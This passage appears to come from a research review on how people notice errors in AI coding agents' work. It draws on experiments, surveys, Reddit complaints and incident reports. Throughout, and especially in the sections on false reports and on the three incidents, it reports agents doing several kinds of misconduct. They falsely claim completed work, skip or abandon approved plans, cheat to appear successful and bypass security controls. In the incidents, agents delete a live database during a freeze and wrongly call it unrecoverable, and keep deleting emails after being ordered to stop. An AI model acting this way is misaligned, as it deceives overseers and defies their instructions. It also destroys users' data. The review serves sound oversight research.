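Participants did six tasks in two rounds of three, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking in about 92% of attempts in both rounds. After allowing for differences between tasks, the rise in recognised defects, from 31% to 54%, was statistically significant. Relevant checks rose from 50% to 63% and revealing evidence from 42% to 57%, but neither rise was significant after the same adjustment.

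Participants had practised by then, but they had also learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One person who had unexpectedly failed a task began to suspect "a trap in the questions". People at work seldom learn so quickly that they have missed an error. The study also doesn't report how often participants flagged correct code as wrong, so some of the improvement could be due to greater suspicion.

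Success varied more between tasks than between rounds. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but one of 12 fixed a defect in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". This defect may have been harder to find because participants had to think of one class ending at the minute another began, whereas the billing brief mentioned refunds. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

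Programmers with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after participants saw their first results.

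Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. However, they gave these ratings at the end of the task, and finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough. Successful attempts also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, but the longer time includes repairing the code. Participants spent a larger share of successful attempts without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart rate measurements did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones.

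### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

A visible failure might remind people that the agent can be wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed a correct task in between. A single success may be enough to make people complacent again, and Dissanayake and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

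But the 11 attempts came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before that round's visible failure. If the effect of a warning simply wore off, the rate should return to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which suggests that something else contributed, such as the particular people in the group. The result held up after an adjustment for task difficulty, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

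### Judging whether a test is right

One proposal for reducing the work of review is for people to check the tests and leave the code to the machine. This assumes that people can tell good tests from bad ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, examined this assumption with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In this study, each assertion stated what should be true of a function's result. Participants saw a correct function with each assertion and judged whether the assertion described the function accurately.

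One function returned the values that two lists had in common, giving each value once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is a single 1. A faulty assertion expected two 1s, because 1 appears twice in the first list, so it would have rejected the correct result. Of the participants who saw it, 10% recognised that it was wrong. For a correct assertion about the same function, 92% recognised that it was right.

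Across all the functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. In the terms of signal detection theory, the hit rate was 0.49 and the false alarm rate was 0.26, so

d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.26) ≈ 0.6

and c is about 0.3. (These values are approximate, because they pool different people and functions.) Participants' reluctance to call an assertion wrong explains why they did better on correct ones. But low sensitivity was the larger problem. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have judged only about 62% of either kind correctly. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

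Explaining the assertions in ordinary language did not help. Comments that left out part of an assertion were the most harmful. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with these comments and 63% with no comment, though that difference could be chance. They were also more confident with these comments (4.25) than with none (3.99). The green ticks in the browsing study may have had a similar effect.

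Participants took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. Nobody had to repair anything, so these times are better evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that noticing an error takes longer than missing it. But they don't show that more time would have helped the participants who missed errors. When ten other programmers thought aloud, they mostly looked for counterexamples after they had begun to suspect an error, so suspicion may have prolonged the checking.

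Programming experience did not predict accuracy in this study. That seems to conflict with *Looks Fine to Me*, where skilled programmers had an advantage, but the tasks were quite different. Most programmers have had to correct a function, but few often write assertions like these.

### How developers say they check

Experiments with short tasks don't show how people divide their attention over a working day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Twelve of them, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so newer agents may have changed some of the developers' habits.

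The developers said they set limits before starting, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small parts. They seldom watched the agent as it worked, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because small tasks finished quickly and left little to see. The developers reviewed the code afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing, for which they used several shortcuts:

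- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

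These shortcuts save a lot of time, and some developers dropped them for important work. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. But relying on tests would miss all the silent defects, because they were designed to pass tests. Another developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. The assertion study suggests this is risky, although a test with a definite input and answer may be easier to judge than a general assertion.

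Of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% said they compared an agent's code with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes line by line in a comparison view, but only 38% relied on automated tests. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Among 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones.

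Developers also say they review code differently when they think AI wrote it. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers don't use more kinds of check on such code, but they rely less on the explanation that comes with it and on trust in the author. That seems sensible, but it may not help them catch more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, nearly all participants did some extra checking, and most still missed the defect.

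### The effort of checking

Repeated checking can be tiring, an effect some researchers call verification fatigue. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it with 60 people and three Python tasks, according to an independent online review of the paper. Participants worked without AI or used the same model through in-code suggestions, a chat, or structured prompts. AI help reduced their immediate workload and made them faster and more accurate. But it also added checking and repair work, which the researchers estimated from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. This extra work partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task.

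Pauses are hard to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed the silent defect spent more of their time not typing, so a measure that counts pauses as a burden may count useful thought as a burden too.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people were trying to understand existing code. The increase appeared for long and short code and at every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that people still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. This need not contradict the reduction in workload that Fan and colleagues found, because their participants were writing code, and the AI could do much of that work for them.

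Being responsible for the code adds to the effort of checking it. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to go through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". In the online posts collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), programmers complained of review fatigue and of having to work out what AI-generated code was meant to do.

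Such complaints show that checking is unpleasant, but tired people can still catch errors. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's testers, who stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Researchers could test whether programmers' checking declines in the same way by planting silent defects early and late in a long day of reviewing.

### Agents compared with other ways of coding

*Looks Fine to Me* required everyone to use the agent in the main tasks, so it can't show whether they would have noticed more errors in code they wrote by hand. Someone who wrote the billing function herself would have had to decide how to handle a refund, which would probably have prevented that error. But confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to" is a mistake programmers easily make themselves, and they may then miss it.

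In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot spent 40 minutes with it and 40 with an agent called OpenHands, on tasks such as fixing bugs in real software. Copilot can complete code as a person types and answer questions in a chat, but the person has to run the code and deal with any errors. OpenHands can edit files, run the code and correct it by itself.

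| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's own time on a correct task | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |

Including the agent's working time, tasks completed correctly took 27.9 minutes with OpenHands, so participants saved effort but did not finish sooner. Of the participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, although the overall preference was not statistically significant. One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand what had changed.

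Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants noticed. The share of correct solutions could be higher because the agent made fewer mistakes or corrected more of them, even if people checked its work no better. The study is also a weaker test of code completion than it appears, because participants mostly pasted the task into Copilot's chat and so gave both tools written instructions. The tools differed mainly in how much they did before the person had to step in.

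*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with coding by hand. Without AI, people checked their code often and briefly as they went. With AI, they finished the earlier stages sooner and had more time left for checking and debugging. Of the 16 people who let the AI write the solution, 11 read through the code to judge its quality and see whether it followed the approach they had in mind. People using AI therefore did more of their checking after the code was written, but did not necessarily check less overall.

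Programmers who check an agent's code are reading code they didn't write. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that code, like handwriting, is much faster to read when it is your own. The same developer pointed out that every request for a correction means reviewing the code again, since the agent may have changed something else. A colleague's code is also unfamiliar, but the colleague can usually explain what she was trying to do. But an author who has misunderstood a requirement may read her own code with the same misunderstanding, so a stranger might catch the error sooner.

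## Errors that users report from everyday delegation

In the coding experiments, researchers chose the defects and then watched whether people found them. In everyday work, users report unplanned errors in tasks they chose themselves. These reports include only errors that somebody noticed, so they are better evidence of how people notice errors than of how often people miss them.

### What people complain about

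In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect or want, such as by changing files outside the task. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of solving the problem. For example, they would count an agent's false claim to have checked an invoice date, but not a misreading of the date by itself.

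A language model sorted the posts into 23 categories of failure. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When Mittal and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 95 posts, it was usually right when it reported a failure (precision 0.95), but it found only about two-thirds of the failures (recall 0.66). These were the most common categories:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
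|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected procedure or an approved plan | 11.5% |
| Gave a false account of its own actions | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

This ranking is a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, and the share who had encountered each failure had almost no relation to its rank on Reddit (Spearman's ρ = 0.03).

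People's unprompted memories were also incomplete. At the start of the survey, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of this kind of failure, and those examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read descriptions of the failures, each category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology at first, but 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it. People may therefore forget to report even the failures they notice.

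### Which failures people think are hard to notice

Each participant read about five failures and rated how serious each one was and how easy it was to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category. Categories they rated as more serious tended to get lower ratings for ease of noticing (ρ = −0.61). Those that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, passing work to other agents without permission, and giving a false account of completed work. Flattery and overconfidence are easier to notice because they appear in the agent's replies.

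People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who had not but thought it could happen to them. This difference does not show that experience teaches people to spot failures, because the two groups answered different questions. People with experience rated the most recent case they remembered, and they must have noticed that case to remember it. The others imagined how easily they would notice such a failure.

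The survey may exaggerate the link between how serious a failure is and how hard it is to notice. People who had not experienced a failure rated it higher on both, and some categories had many more such people than others. Thirteen of 17 raters had encountered an overconfident agent, but only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. By the survey's estimates, that difference in experience alone would make exposing private information seem about 0.4 points more serious and 0.3 points harder to notice than overconfidence. The categories' average seriousness ranged from 1.83 to 4.24, so differences in experience probably explain only part of the link. Some participants may also have rated a failure as serious because they thought they would miss it.

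These ratings record how easy participants thought each failure would be to notice, not how often people notice it. Participants rated each failure after reading its name, a definition and a story about it, so they knew what to look for. People can also badly misjudge their own checking, as the overconfident programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

### False reports and abandoned plans

Two of the common failures on Reddit deserve more attention because they undermine the checks people rely on most.

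Users report that agents sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done. In one post, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user discovered that one was unchanged. The agent had written a function that nothing in the program used. In a scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on real posts, an agent reported creating a document and removing a repeated paragraph from three files. The document was empty and the three files were unchanged. When the user objected, the agent repeated that it had made the changes.

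A supervisor who reads only the closing message would miss both the empty document and the unused function. Asking the agent again doesn't help much, because the answer comes from the same source as the report. Anyone who opens the document will see that it is empty, but the unused function is harder to notice because its file exists and the code may look fine. To find it, the user has to run the program or search it for the function's name. After discovering a false report, the user in the scenario also had to recheck every other success the agent had reported in that session.

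The second failure is a departure from an approved plan. In another scenario, a user asked an agent to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification. The agent proposed a plan that included a small tool for deleting old notifications, which the user could run later. The user approved the plan. Within a few minutes, the agent had run a command that emptied every collection in the live database. The user found out by refreshing the page that displayed the data.

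The plan was sound, as it was for the trip to Japan in the experiment on approving plans, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. Some departures from a plan also leave no sign in the finished work. If an agent fixes a bug but skips the planned tests, the code looks the same as if the tests had passed.

The two failures are worse together. If an agent skips a step and then reports that it followed the plan, its report will match the plan. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues who treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done would be especially likely to miss the skipped step. A supervisor needs evidence other than the agent's own account, such as the changed files or the contents of the database.

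Some users had learned to check the agent's work themselves. After an agent changed more than it should have, one survey participant made a habit of reviewing the actual changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Across all failures, though, the most common longer-term remedy was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies participants described. Better instructions may prevent a failure, but they don't help the user notice when the agent ignores them.

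### Noticing an error in time

Noticing an error helps prevent harm only if there is still time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing an error from having time to act on it, in a taxonomy of 695 incidents from two public databases. It defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. The paper classes incidents as low-autonomy if a person took part in each step, for example by reading each chatbot reply, and as high-autonomy if the system acted by itself between the points where a person was involved.

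Four of their twelve kinds of failure concern what happens once something has gone wrong. One incident can count under several of them.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 25 | 17 |
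| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

The second row differs most between the two groups. People saw the error but had no chance to stop it in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. The error was obvious, but it happened too fast for any supervisor to stop it.

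Wang and colleagues point out that these numbers don't measure how common each failure is in ordinary use. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so some of the difference may come from changes in the products or in what journalists chose to report. Even the first row contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, because an unnoticed error would not have been recorded.

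When an agent does damage at a steady rate, the total depends on two delays:

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose the invoice owner's agent starts overwriting one file per second. She notices after 10 seconds but needs another minute to reach her computer from another room. Someone who measured only whether she noticed would count this as a success, even though she loses 70 files, 60 of them after noticing. Noticing twice as fast would have saved five files, while a stop button on her phone that worked immediately would have saved 60.

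### Three incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs from written instructions. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

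Lemkin noticed the deletion himself. Tom's Hardware reports that he was still positive about the agent at the end of his eighth day with it and discovered the deletion on the ninth. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he suspected that the database had disappeared "between my last session and now", alongside a screenshot that appears to show the agent's output. He therefore probably noticed within a day, when he returned to the project. He then questioned the agent, which confirmed that it had acted without permission.

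The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He seems to have believed this at first, although he had already caught the agent producing fake data and false test reports. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback as returning a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, so the damage was less severe than the agent's report had made it seem. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said.

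The second incident involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can handle files and email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked it to look through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). OpenClaw began deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

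Yue saw the deletions as they happened. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the messages in which she ordered the agent to stop. It continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to end the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, and Wang and colleagues describe the deletions as irreversible. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which had given her reason to trust it. Such a trial is sensible, but it doesn't show how an agent will behave with a much larger inbox.

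Yue noticed her agent's error much sooner than Lemkin noticed his, yet she lost her emails and he recovered his data. Both had told their agents to wait for permission, but the instructions did not prevent the agents from acting. Lemkin's case suggests that discovering an error late can do little harm if the user can undo the action. Yue needed a way to stop the agent as soon as she noticed the error, and sending it messages did not work.

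The third error was less obvious. The consulting firm Deloitte used a set of AI tools to write a report for an Australian government department, for a fee of A$440,000. Wang and colleagues recount that the report contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. The tools had less autonomy than the two agents, and people at the firm had the chance to check the text before they published it.

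The report in this case looked like any other, and no data disappeared. A reader could notice the error only by looking up the references or knowing the field well enough to doubt them. Most reports that people write with AI have far fewer readers than a government report, so this kind of error could easily go unnoticed in them.

### Regretting an action that went well

Sometimes people object to what an agent did even when the result is good. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret. In its study, twenty computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. They then rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

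| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One thought it risky to let the agent send an email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

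Pochampally and colleagues distinguish this reaction from the automation surprises that pilots experience, because the students understood what the agent had done and only wished it had asked first. They say the students reacted this way because the email had reached another person and could not be recalled. Choosing the wrong file for a course could have been more serious, but the student could still check the agent's answer before submitting anything.

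This explanation is plausible, but the email task differed from the others in several ways. It also had the lowest rating for success, so some students may have been unhappy with the email itself.

It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to write and send an email, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it once it was written. That student still expected to review it first, in case there was something to add or leave out. This looks like a specification error. The students wanted to approve the final text but hadn't said so, and many may not have realised they wanted to until the email had gone. A checkpoint before sending would have let them realise this while they could still act on it.

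In the schedule task, the agent saved the schedule as a file as well as showing it. Eight of the 20 students commented on this, and one of them complained that the agent had not mentioned the file. The other 12 may have missed it, or they may have seen it and not cared. A lack of regret would not show which, because people can only regret an action they know about.

### Errors nobody reports

An error appears in a collection of reports only if someone notices it and thinks it worth reporting. People often miss silent errors and decide that minor ones aren't worth reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failures nobody noticed, or that organisations dealt with internally, rarely enter the public record. Dramatic errors make better stories than routine ones such as a misfiled invoice. When Yue, an AI safety expert, posted about losing control of her own inbox, the post drew close to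 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

This bias can make an agent seem to improve when it is getting worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users notice 90% of visible errors and 10% of silent ones, and report a tenth of those they notice. If a new version of the agent makes half as many visible errors but twice as many silent ones, users could report fewer errors even though the total has risen.

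| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Silent errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors noticed | 1,000 | 650 |
| Errors reported | 100 | 65 |

The new version makes 25% more errors, but the number of reports falls by 35%.

The same problem makes trends in the Reddit reports hard to interpret. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from about 31% to 21% of the reported failures. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the share could also have fallen because users started giving agents longer tasks and checking each step less, or because complaints about other failures increased.

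The survey has a similar bias. Only five of 17 people reported an agent bypassing a security control, and only four reported one cheating to make its work appear successful. These failures may be uncommon, or people may seldom discover them. Across all the categories, people tended to report more experience of failures that were easier to notice (ρ = 0.46). This correlation is consistent with many harder-to-notice failures going undetected, but doesn't prove that they did.

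Reports can also contain false alarms. Mittal and colleagues relied on users' accounts, and some users may have misunderstood correct work or forgotten what they had asked for. Reports therefore give neither a hit rate nor a false alarm rate. Estimating either would require examining a random sample of agents' work, including work that nobody had complained about.

These reports also can't show whether people notice more errors when they work by hand. Someone who drags a file into the wrong folder usually puts it back and has no reason to post about it on Reddit. Wang and colleagues' low-autonomy incidents don't provide the missing comparison, because an AI system produced those errors too. Having many complaints about agents but no matching collection of mistakes made by hand could make agents look worse than they are, even if people miss just as many of their own errors.
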